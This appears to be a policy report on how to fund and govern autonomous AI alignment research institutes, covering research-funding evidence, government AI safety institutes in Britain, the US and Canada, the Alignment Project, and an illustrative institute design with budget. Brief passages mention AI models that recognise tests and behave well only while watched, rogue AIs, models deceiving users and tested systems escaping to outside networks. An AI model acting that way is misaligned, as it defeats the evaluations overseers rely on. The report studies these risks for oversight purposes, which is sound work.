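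Scientists don't move at random, and a top university may hire someone just as a promising line of work is about to produce results. The estimate also covers everything about a place, including its equipment, students, colleagues and reputation. And a high average doesn't show what the next million dollars would achieve there, which the studies of grant size are meant to measure. Chandra and Xu could be right that the setting matters a great deal, while the reviewers are also right that adding more money to the same setting achieves less and less.

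### When a leading scientist is lost

The best evidence on what makes a research centre productive comes from two shocks to German and Austrian universities: the dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists after 1933, and the Allied bombing. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compares how these shocks affected physics, chemistry and mathematics departments. A department's losses in either shock depended very little on how productive it would otherwise have been, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than comparisons between scientists with different funding.

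Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output was still lower decades later, whereas losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Dismissing leading scientists did much more damage than the average dismissal because they had attracted other good people. In an earlier study of the same dismissals, Waldinger found no measurable fall in the work of the colleagues who stayed. Departments seem to have declined mainly because they could no longer recruit as well, and less because the remaining scientists could no longer exchange ideas with those who had been dismissed.

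This supports the Harnack principle in one respect, because if outstanding people bring others with them, it is right to spend on the person first and the building second. It also shows a drawback of the model, since an institute that depends on one person for recruitment can lose its standing for a generation.

Losing a leading scientist may affect a whole field differently from a department. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more. These outsiders' papers drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Newcomers were less likely to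 enter a subfield when the scientist's former associates sat on grant committees and editorial boards.

The study suggests that a dominant scientist discourages competitors without having to block them. It doesn't show that fields are better off without their stars, since it leaves out the work the dead scientists would have done. A director who controls money and jobs for 20 years could discourage competitors on a larger scale, particularly in a small field. If so, closing or changing a department when its director retires would also benefit people outside the institute. This is a reason to keep departing directors out of the choice of their successors.

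### Four effects that usually come together

Long-term funding, freedom, large sums and careful selection of researchers nearly always come together, including at HHMI and the Max Planck Society. Studies have only partly separated their effects.

| Factor | Closest anyone has come | What remains mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | HHMI against NIH grants | Freedom, larger sums and tolerance of failure |
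| Autonomy | Core against competitive funding in Japan | Who applied for grants, and which ideas panels chose |
| Amount of money | Studies of grant size | The strength of the scientists who win large grants |
| Selection | Matching on earlier records, and the split between changed and unchanged projects in Japan | Promise that only the selectors could see |

Waldinger's result on people and buildings is stronger causal evidence than any of these, but it concerns who works at an institute, not how the state funds them. The HHMI study makes it likely that long terms, generous funding and freedom together improve the work of strong mid-career scientists. No one has shown how much of this benefit would remain if a government offered long terms with less money, or the same money with less freedom.

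A funder could test whether long-term autonomy produces better research by selecting, say, 100 finalists of similar quality and randomly giving half of them ten years of funding to use as they choose and the other half the same total as a series of project grants. A single institute couldn't run this test, because with only three or five directors, chance would hide any effect of the funding. The funder would also have to wait most of a decade for results, and many scientists would dislike losing a directorship to a lottery.

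### How far the results carry over to AI

Most of this evidence comes from biology, physics and chemistry, where a good question can stay open for 20 years. In alignment research, a new generation of systems can make a question obsolete within a year or two. This strengthens the case for flexible funding, since a project grant may bind its holder to studying a model that nobody uses any more. But expertise in current methods also dates quickly, which is a reason to avoid very long appointments. The HHMI study supports terms of about five years with a lenient first review, which suit a fast-moving field better than a 20-year directorship.

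Selection by track record also works less well in a young field. Few alignment researchers have 20 years of results, and those who do mostly earned their reputations in other parts of AI. For alignment, the findings about junior researchers in Japan and in the creative groups are therefore more relevant than the results for established biologists. Those findings support funding more small groups with their own budgets rather than a few large departments.

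The older evidence is least reliable on computing power. Waldinger's universities could teach and do mathematics in borrowed rooms, and they got their buildings back. An alignment group without enough computing power can't run some experiments at all, however good its people are. Diminishing returns may not hold either, because half the computing needed to train a model of a certain size doesn't produce half a result. Dividing the money equally among many groups could therefore leave all of them unable to train the model. Interpretation of small models, theory and test design cost much less, so the case for spreading money still applies to them.

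The industrial laboratories that Heinze and colleagues studied may be a closer model than a university. Four of the 20 achievements came from these laboratories. Their scientists had stable core funding, skilled technicians and expensive instruments without having to write grant proposals. One interviewee described industry as "equipment rich and labour poor" and universities as the reverse. But these conditions later deteriorated, and many researchers moved to universities. By the time of the study, only one of the four groups was still in an industrial laboratory.

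The last difficulty is that outcome measures such as citations and novelty scores are higher for work that other researchers take up, and a method for controlling AI systems can become popular before anyone has shown that it works. A careful demonstration that the method fails might be an institute's most useful result that year and still earn few citations. Evaluators of an alignment institute should therefore also check whether its warnings proved correct, whether other teams could repeat its results, and whether developers changed their systems because of those results.

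## Government-run AI safety institutes and public grants for alignment

Britain, the United States and Canada have each set up a safety institute that, unlike a Max Planck institute, is run by the government. Britain's also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. How free such a body is depends partly on who appoints its head, who sets its agenda, who can change its mission and who may block publication. At a Max Planck institute, no minister can decide any of these matters alone. The table shows who held these powers at the newer bodies in November 2026.

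| | Who appoints the head | Who sets the agenda | Who can change the mission | Who may block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Its leaders, within a remit from ministers | Ministers | No public rule known |
| US center | The Commerce Department, subject to the White House | Its leaders, under the commerce secretary's directives | The commerce secretary or the president | The administration, which has done so |
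| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Presumably the federal government | The government, with CIFAR running the research programme | The federal government | No public rule known |
| Alignment Project | The UK institute, which leads it | The UK institute, with expert advisers | The UK institute and its ministers | No public rule known |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government argued that the ability to build powerful AI systems had outpaced the ability to make them safe, so governments needed their own technical experts.

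The AI Security Institute has been generously funded. In mid-2026, its website listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government's 2025 spending plans included £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Treasury added £120 million in October 2026, increasing that sum by half, according to its *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

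The institute can also test leading models before release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations that had early access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This access depends on the companies' consent, because the institute has no regulatory powers.

Ministers have changed the UK AI Safety Institute's mission and its place in government. In February 2025 Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had also "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, and had set up a team on criminal misuse. He later pressed the Alan Turing Institute to focus on defence.

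Kyle maintained in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the new name better matched what the team had always done. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the team's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, agreed, while the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was disappointed. Hogarth may be right that the daily work changed little. Kyle kept the risk of AI systems escaping human control within the remit, so alignment research could continue. But Kyle had ruled out a subject without needing a vote in Parliament or the scientists' consent.

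In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Cabinet Office also took on responsibility for getting the civil service to use more AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, but it creates a conflict of interest because the same department now promotes AI systems and tests whether they are dangerous.

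The institute's leaders also have close ties to government. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on technology, had become director. His predecessor returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

### The US center and its three names

The American institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The center's new tasks included helping companies write voluntary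 standards and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

It also continued to test American models, and in May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often removed or weakened safeguards for these tests so that the evaluators could see what the models could do.

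The White House nevertheless took control of the center's leadership and publications. In April 2026 it removed the new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. A government could reasonably worry about a regulator's ties to a company it tests, but that is different from disliking the company. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

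The center also had little influence on the year's biggest decision about AI models, the Commerce Department's restriction of foreign access to Mythos and Fable. It had apparently tested the technology only days earlier. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer's main funder also pays for alignment research, so the outlet has a reason to want a stronger center, but its account of the leadership and the halt to publication agrees with later reporting.

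In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month several companies also signed a voluntary accord to monitor their own models, hire outside assessors and set up board committees to receive the reports (Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026)). The administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they comply.

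*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) described how officials at the center had allegedly been told to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. The center still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

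The center therefore still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but in practice it may now answer to the White House. That could change again soon. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Trump has given the new force, led by the director of national intelligence, 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI.

The center's funding is another weakness. The UK institute's £66 million (about 88 million dollars) is nearly nine times the center's regular 10 million dollars. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it also counts half of a two-year, 10-million-dollar loan to the center. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to 20 million dollars and write its tasks into law. A president would then find it harder to abolish those tasks but could still leave the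 center without a head.

### Canada's institute and CIFAR

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a federal body, but its research programme runs through CIFAR. This puts an organisation with its own scientific reputation between the minister and the researchers. Like the Haldane principle in Britain, the arrangement gives individual projects some protection but doesn't secure the programme's federal funding.

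Canada's AI chairs, which CIFAR also manages, offer more freedom because they fund a person. In May 2026, CIFAR (2026) announced 42 new and renewed chairs, funded with 24 million Canadian dollars. That averages about 570,000 dollars per chair, or 114,000 a year over five years. The chairs cover all of AI, not just safety.

Canadian researchers also rely on foreign companies for the models they study. In July 2026 Anthropic promised 10 million Canadian dollars, mostly as credits for using its Claude models, to universities, hospitals and the national AI institutes, including Vector and Mila. The company said it would have no control over research directions or findings, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. BetaKit also reports that Canada's government got access to an early version of Mythos in June, shortly before the United States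 temporarily banned foreign access. Even if Anthropic keeps its promise, a similar ban could cut off researchers' access to its models.

### The Alignment Project

The UK institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. By the end of its first round, the fund had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million (AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). The average grant was therefore roughly £450,000. Researchers could also get computing credits and advice from the institute's alignment team, and private investors offered venture capital for commercial ideas.

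This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the biggest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The sum was still smaller than ARIA's £59 million programme on mathematically verified AI safety, and equalled about five months of the UK institute's budget.

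A grant from the fund gives a researcher more independence than a job at the institute. Grantees stay with their own employers, so a minister can't dismiss or reassign them. But they have less security than a Max Planck director because these are project grants. The institute expects to offer other academic grants but has said it is unlikely to run a similar round in 2026, so a grantee whose first results raise a bigger question may have nowhere to apply.

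### Company money in a public fund

The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), several charities, and government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

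OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant didn't influence how the fund chose projects. This is credible, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals and the grant let the fund accept more of them. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helped administer the grant.

The companies could still influence the next round. Suppose a grantee shows that a safety method OpenAI relies on fails in larger models. OpenAI might take the result well, but it could also give nothing next time. The institute would know that it could lose a fifth of the fund this way when it decides which topics to invite.

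Some of the fund's seven advisers also have ties to the companies. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The other advisers include Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. The fund would lose a lot of expertise if it excluded everyone with a company connection, but advisers could stay out of decisions that affect their own company.

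OpenAI's view of what outsiders should study matters more than either of these. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers should explore theory and new concepts. There are good reasons for this division of labour, including OpenAI's point that today's methods may stop working. But it also leaves the study of OpenAI's products mostly to OpenAI. A grantee could be completely free to publish and still lack the access to a company's best model needed to find problems that would embarrass the company.

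Researchers are therefore independent of the companies only if the companies stay out of the selection, the researchers can examine the companies' models without permission for each study, and they can find other funding if a company leaves. The Alignment Project has many funders, which helps if one leaves, but it can't compel any company to provide access to its models.

### The case for institutes inside government

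The strongest argument for a government-run institute is that it can already do the most important tests. Companies are reluctant to give outsiders an unreleased model without its safeguards, since a leak could help criminals, but they have given such models to the US center, whose agreements allow testing in classified settings. Staff with security clearance can compare a model's knowledge of weapons or cyber-attacks with secret information that university researchers aren't allowed to see.

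Government institutes can also act quickly. The UK institute hired more than 100 technical staff and launched a large grant fund in less than three years, whereas the Max Planck Society starts looking for a new director four years before a retirement. The UK institute's results can also reach decision-makers directly. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

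The UK institute's tests also seem to affect the companies' products. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses the UK institute had discovered, but none from the US center. So companies will sometimes publish unwelcome findings from a government institute, at least when they can fix the faults first.

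Some people told the Associated Press that the US center's new ties to the White House could bring it more attention and money. This is plausible, given how little influence it had in the Commerce Department.

### When a result embarrasses a minister or a supplier

A scientist at a government institute has little protection if a minister dislikes the results. Neither the British nor the American body is known to offer its staff anything like the Max Planck right to record a dissent. No British minister is known to have suppressed one of the institute's reports, but the American administration stopped publication without having to change any law.

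Ministers want to protect AI adoption as well as their reputations. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the British government said that renaming its institute in 2025 would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". A finding that a widely used model deceives its users would lower confidence and slow uptake.

The institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Access is voluntary, so a company can respond to a harsh report by sending its next model late, or not at all. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

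The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about three times the institute's annual budget, but credits cost a company less than their listed price. Officials who want the lab to succeed now have a reason to avoid a public quarrel with either company, although nothing suggests that the companies asked for lenient testing in return.

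A government scientist can still warn ministers and the company in private, which may be the fastest way to get a dangerous fault fixed. If they ignore the warning, the scientist can resign, but would lose access to the model and probably couldn't publish anything learned from secret material. Outside researchers then couldn't repeat the test.

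## Designing a publicly funded, autonomous alignment institute

Since 2022, several researchers and a think tank have proposed AI institutes that would be more independent than a government-run safety institute. Yoshua Bengio came closest to proposing a publicly funded institute for alignment research, but he left most of the design open. The other proposals give more detail on funding or governance, but their institutes would do somewhat different work.

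### What others have proposed

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) called for a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but not control the work. The laboratories would develop defences against rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to.

Bengio ruled out companies because investors would push them to expand their market share, even if that made their AI somewhat less safe. An AI that can't act on its own, for example, is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He ruled out government laboratories because a government could use advances in AI against other countries or its opponents at home. He wanted several laboratories so that if one democracy failed, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have systems of similar power. An umbrella organisation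 would set common standards and might pool computing power and part of the funding.

Bengio gave no budget for the laboratories and no rules for appointing their heads. He also wanted them to keep much of their research confidential, because attackers could learn from published defences. In comments to an American advisory committee, he compared them to academic laboratories that would do classified research and share it only within the network. Outsiders then couldn't check the results, and governments would influence who worked there by granting or refusing security clearances. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still argued for managing advanced AI internationally. But LawZero, which he launched that year, is a single non-profit, not a network of state-funded laboratories.

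In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, proposed a British national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. The laboratory would test the most capable AI systems, look for ways to control them and, within five years, become the research arm of an international regulator. The think tank wanted a technical expert in charge, perhaps the head of a leading company's laboratory, with freedoms like ARIA's. It cited DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide to the cost.

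The think tank's main reason for combining research and regulation was that regulators can't write good rules for AI without constant research. That is a fair argument, but combining the two weakens the laboratory's independence, because ministers answer for regulation and will want a say in it. The proposal has no clear protection against a minister who changes the mission. Britain instead set up the AI Security Institute inside a ministry, with about 7 per cent of DeepMind's former budget, and ministers later changed its mission.

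In May 2022 Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, proposed an institute at an American university that the United States and its allies would fund together. The member governments would choose broad priorities, but independent academics would select the projects, and the governments would have no part in approving results. They considered three ways of funding it:

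- **A cooperative agreement with the National Science Foundation** is quick to set up. But the foundation's existing AI institutes receive at most 4 million dollars a year for five years, with one possible renewal.
- **A federally funded research centre** gets stable money for large projects, but takes longer to establish and always has the US government as its main client.
- **An endowed foundation** costs little to run. The US–Israel Binational Science Foundation spends 95 per cent of its budget on grants, but neither government has added to its endowment since 1984, and it struggles to keep up with research costs.

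Zhang and colleagues preferred the cooperative agreement, largely because it was fast, but also advised the members to consider an endowment. Their institute would study AI that supports democratic values and economic growth, not alignment in particular. Its researchers would also compete for project money, so they would have much less freedom than a Max Planck director.

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) is the only one of the four with an itemised budget, which totals 11.62 million dollars a year. Ten senior scholars and four postdocs would study how companies and governments compete over AI and which rules might work. Because this is governance research, they wouldn't need access to AI models, and computing and data would cost only 300,000 dollars a year.

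Wallsten proposes an endowment of 250 million dollars, paid mostly by AI companies and perhaps partly by foundations. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no right to take the money back. Wallsten also wants the institute to be independent of universities, because of what happened to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks. The faculty that housed it stopped it from raising money in 2020 and later declined to renew contracts, and the university closed it in 2024. Some accounts also blame controversies over its director for the closure.

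The order of Wallsten's steps is a weakness. Two or three AI companies would help fund the first two years, while the institute used its early research to attract donors to the endowment. The institute would therefore depend most on the companies while it was choosing its first scholars and questions. Wallsten warns that founders influence an institution more than anyone who comes later.

He also takes seriously the objections that existing bodies could do the work and that AI governance is too vague a problem for one institute to solve. He answers that 12 million dollars a year is a small loss if the institute proves unnecessary. This argument is weaker for technical alignment research, which costs more and which several groups already do.

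### The alignment groups in Tübingen

Some of that work takes place at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, in south-west Germany. It is the closest thing to an autonomous alignment institute that now exists. Maksym Andriushchenko has led its AI Safety and Alignment group since September 2025. Jonas Geiping's group studies safe and efficient learning, and Sahar Abdelnabi also works on AI safety. According to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi are independent group leaders who also belong to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

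| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Hector Foundation | 100 million euros over ten years | The whole ELLIS Institute |
| Baden-Württemberg | 25 million euros | The whole ELLIS Institute |
| Coefficient Giving, an American charitable funder | 1 million dollars | Andriushchenko's safety research |
| British government, through the Alignment Project | Five full-time researchers for two years | Research by all three leaders' groups |

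The first two figures come from Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. Cyber Valley is a regional AI alliance, and the Max Planck Society says it owns 49 per cent of the alliance's company. If the state's contribution also covers ten years, the institute has about 12.5 million euros of core money a year, of which only a fifth is public. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft calls the Hector money an endowment, but the institute spends it over ten years, so it provides no permanent income.

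The groups started quickly. Andriushchenko had a large outside grant within about four months (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*). The British grant followed in February and pays for research on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026, *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*). A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, so this research matters for every other safety test.

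The researchers also work with AI companies. In his profile for Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI, Maksym Andriushchenko says he has helped look for weaknesses in OpenAI and Anthropic models. DeepMind and xAI have used tests he helped write. These contacts make the research more useful, but the companies can end them. Tübingen shows that young group leaders can start alignment research quickly within a larger institute, but not that a state will fund such work for decades, because most of the core money is private and the British grant lasts two years.

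### One possible design

The table gives one possible set of rules, with illustrative figures, for an alignment institute that the German federal government might found with several partners.

| Clause | Illustrative rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Four, with ten-year terms and one possible renewal for five years; eight junior groups with their own budgets | Dependence on one person, and departments that last 20 years |
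| Appointments | Outside scientists run each search within nine months and can reject any candidate | An imposed director, like Jander at Haber's institute |
| Legal form | A registered association that owns its equipment | Orders from a ministry or a sole shareholder |
| Supervisory board | Seven outside scientists, two government delegates, one elected staff member and one legal expert; directors attend without a vote | Managers who supervise themselves |
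| Payers | Federal government 40%, EU 25%, host state 15%, two other European governments 10% each | A threat from one government |
| Grant | Ten years, with a decision every five years on extending it; fixed quarterly payments that rise with research costs | Withheld money and inflation |
| Reserve | One year's budget, which the payers provide at the start | A bad agreement under financial pressure |
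| Sponsors | At most 5% of the budget from all AI companies, their main suppliers and investors, including computing credits | Gradual capture |
| Complaints | Outside investigators whom several research organisations share; the board confirms or lifts a suspension within two weeks | Retaliation, and procedural disputes like Boivin's |
| Reviews | Advice in years 2 and 7; decisions on directors in years 5 and 10 | Reviews that change nothing |
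| Closure | A department ends with its director's term; closing the institute takes two poor reviews and eight of 11 board votes | Weak research that continues, and closure for political reasons |

The association's members would be the institute's senior researchers and a larger number of outside scientists. Ministries and companies couldn't join. To limit the founders' influence, scientific academies in the countries that fund the institute could nominate the seven scientists on the board, whose terms would end in different years. No one who works for an AI company or owns shares in one could sit on the board.

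The founders would set only a broad theme, such as how to make advanced AI systems controllable, and leave the methods to the directors. A small testing team would have a permanent mandate. Directors would keep the right to return to a university chair, which would make a ten-year term less risky for them.

The Max Planck Society's promised increases depend on yearly budgets, so the institute's ten-year grant needs to be a contract it can enforce in court. If the governments extended the grant on time in year 5, the institute would have funding until year 15. If they gave notice to end it, they would provide three years of money for winding down, as at the Leibniz institutes. Finance ministries would probably resist such a long commitment. The EU's share is also uncertain, since most EU research money goes to project grants.

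An endowment would avoid these negotiations but cost far more at the start. Wallsten's institute would spend about 4.6 per cent of its endowment each year, so the endowment would have to earn that much above inflation to keep its value. At the same rate, an institute that spends 36 million euros a year would need about 775 million euros. A smaller reserve is more realistic for governments, though it wouldn't keep the institute open indefinitely.

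### What it would cost

The budget below is also illustrative, in 2026 euros. Salaries include the employer's costs.

| Item | Million euros a year |
|---|---|
| 4 directors at 350,000 euros | 1.4 |
| 8 junior group leaders at 175,000 euros | 1.4 |
| 40 researchers at 130,000 euros | 5.2 |
| 20 research engineers at 160,000 euros | 3.2 |
| 24 doctoral students at 75,000 euros | 1.8 |
| 24 technical and administrative staff at 75,000 euros | 1.8 |
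| Computing | 10.0 |
| Security | 2.5 |
| Paid access to companies' models | 1.0 |
| Premises, energy and equipment | 3.7 |
| Visiting researchers and travel | 1.2 |
| Reviews, complaints and a fund for changing supervisors | 1.0 |
| Contingency | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **36.0** |

The Max Planck Society's funding provides a rough check on these costs. In 2025 the Society received 2,212.5 million euros of institutional funding, including some special grants, or about 26 million for each of its roughly 85 institutes. The illustrative institute would cost 10 million more than that, a difference equal to its computing budget. It would employ 120 people, about half the Max Planck average of 237, and pay them more.

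The average covers very different operations, from small institutes to fusion experiments, and includes central administration. New directors also need money for equipment. In its financial plan to 2030, the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft expects possible commitments of about 159 million euros for such start-up packages. The founders would have to budget for a one-off cost of this kind on top of the 36 million a year and the reserve.

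#### Pay

The average member of staff would cost about 123,000 euros, compared with roughly 73,000 at the Max Planck Society, but the institute still couldn't match the best company offers. Wallsten has the same problem with salaries of 200,000 to 300,000 dollars for his senior scholars, and hopes that freedom, good colleagues and no teaching will make up the difference.

That may work for directors and group leaders, who would choose their own topics, but it is less likely to work for engineers, who would mostly build what others need. The institute could offer engineers two-year posts and more responsibility than they would have in a large company. It could also adopt Wallsten's visiting programme, in which 20 to 30 researchers a year come for three to six months without giving up their jobs.

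Even if the institute were exempt from the federal pay rule, the EU, where its rules allow, or the other governments would have to fund any pay above public-sector rates, say 3 million euros a year. Without those partners, the institute would have to cut salaries or turn to private donors.

#### Computing and security

At an assumed price of 2.50 euros an hour, 10 million euros would rent 4 million hours on advanced AI chips, or about 450 chips running all year. That would support many experiments on existing models but wouldn't be enough to build models that rival the largest companies'. The institute would therefore have to choose questions it could study in smaller or openly available models, or get access to the companies' models.

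Zhang and colleagues suggest renting commercial computing power at first and building a facility later. Wallsten also supports waiting, because it is easier to add computing power than to find good uses for machines bought too early. Because some of the largest cloud providers also develop or finance AI, the institute should pay them the normal price and spread its work between at least two providers, with part of it on public machines.

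The institute would need to protect confidential models and dangerous findings from theft, and to stop the systems it tests from reaching outside networks. The 2.5 million euros for security would pay for isolated computers, secure rooms and outside experts who try to break in, but it would probably be far too little if the institute held the most advanced models itself. It would be safer to run most tests on the companies' machines, under a contract that bars the companies from watching or changing the experiments.

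### Access to closed models

Wallsten avoids the access problem by choosing questions that don't require any models. An alignment institute can do this for theory and some experiments, but testing whether a particular commercial system deceives its users requires access to that system.

The Tony Blair Institute suggested that companies could promise access voluntarily or that the law could require it. It also proposed that governments buy powerful models only from companies that had let the laboratory test them. This condition would suit an independent institute because governments could impose it as customers, without creating a regulator. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a short online proposal, would go further by letting state-funded safety companies block unsafe systems. That power would turn researchers into regulators, who would have to hear appeals and defend each decision in court.

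The paying governments could put the purchasing condition in a separate law that covers every qualified research institute, not just this one. A minister then couldn't quietly remove one institute's access. If a later parliament repealed the law, the institute would lose its right to test the models but keep its staff, money and legal form. The condition would cover only models that companies want to sell to those governments, so a company could avoid testing by keeping its most advanced system for internal use, or by deciding that the public contracts weren't worth the scrutiny.

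### Publishing dangerous findings

A paper that explains how to make a model help with a cyber-attack could also teach attackers. Bengio proposes sharing such research only among trusted laboratories. But a government or company could then suppress an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

The institute could instead publish by default but allow a company 90 days to fix a fault first. A panel of three outside scientists, none with ties to the company, could extend the delay or withhold technical details. Neither the company nor a minister would have a vote. The panel would have to publish the number of findings it held back and review each one every year.

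Such a panel would slow some useful work, and its members could misjudge a danger. A government could also bypass the panel by using secrecy laws or by refusing its members the clearance they need to read a file. The founders could limit this risk by keeping all classified work out of the institute. The institute would then be unable to run some tests that the government-run institutes can, but it would have fewer results that a minister could lawfully suppress.

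### Stress tests

Suppose a new federal research minister wants the institute to stop studying commercial products and concentrate on foreign AI. The minister can't give the association orders, and the government delegates have only two of 11 votes. If the minister stopped the federal payments of 14.4 million euros a year, the institute could sue, and its reserve of 36 million euros would cover the gap for two and a half years. If the host state also withheld its money, the reserve would last less than two years. The greatest danger is that the other governments agree with the minister, as the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's funders agreed on rearmament. The minister could also wait and refuse to extend the grant in year 5.

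A company that dislikes a critical paper might end the institute's access to its models. It could withdraw little funding, because the sponsor cap limits contributions from all AI companies together to 1.8 million euros, and none of the planned budget depends on that money. Ending access would also put the company's public contracts at risk under the purchasing condition. But the company could comply in form only, by providing an old version or answering requests slowly. A foreign government could also ban access, as the United States did temporarily with Anthropic's most advanced models. The institute could report every delay publicly and continue with openly available models, but it would then be unable to answer some questions about the company's best system.

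If a director bullied staff, the complaints clause would let the managers suspend the director at once and bring in outside investigators. Doctoral contracts would cover the whole expected length of the degree, and students could change supervisors without losing their data or pay. Complaints would be hard to keep anonymous, however. With 24 students across four departments and eight junior groups, the average team has two, so a director could often guess who had complained. The board might also hesitate to lose a director who attracts other good researchers. The junior groups would have separate budgets, so their work could at least continue during a suspension.

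A mistaken research agenda is harder to detect, because the people best able to judge it may share the mistake. The founders could choose directors who disagree about which methods will work, and the testing team could try to break the institute's own methods. Wallsten would revise or abandon his institute if, after five years, its research hadn't demonstrably informed a single decision. He also wants reviewers who have no stake in the institute's survival or in getting the next review contract.

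The year-5 reviewers of an alignment institute should look at whether its findings held up, as well as who used them, because a minister can ignore a correct warning. The reviewers could still end a good line of research that needed more time. Wallsten also worries that institutes drift towards questions they can easily measure, which is a particular risk for the testing team because it can always produce another score.

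### When AI moves faster than the grant

Even with a quick version of the Max Planck method, the main departments might not start work until almost three years after the decision to found the institute. This assumes that the founders need a year to agree on the money and nine months to find each director, and that the directors need another year to hire their teams. Companies might replace their models several times in those three years, and a result that takes two more years could describe systems that nobody uses.

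The founders could shorten the wait by opening the junior groups first. The group leaders, like those in Tübingen, could start within months, perhaps as guests of an existing institute, while the search for directors continued. The core grant would let everyone change topic without a new application. The institute could also leave a fifth of its computing money, 2 million euros a year, unassigned and distribute it every six months to whichever experiments had become most urgent.

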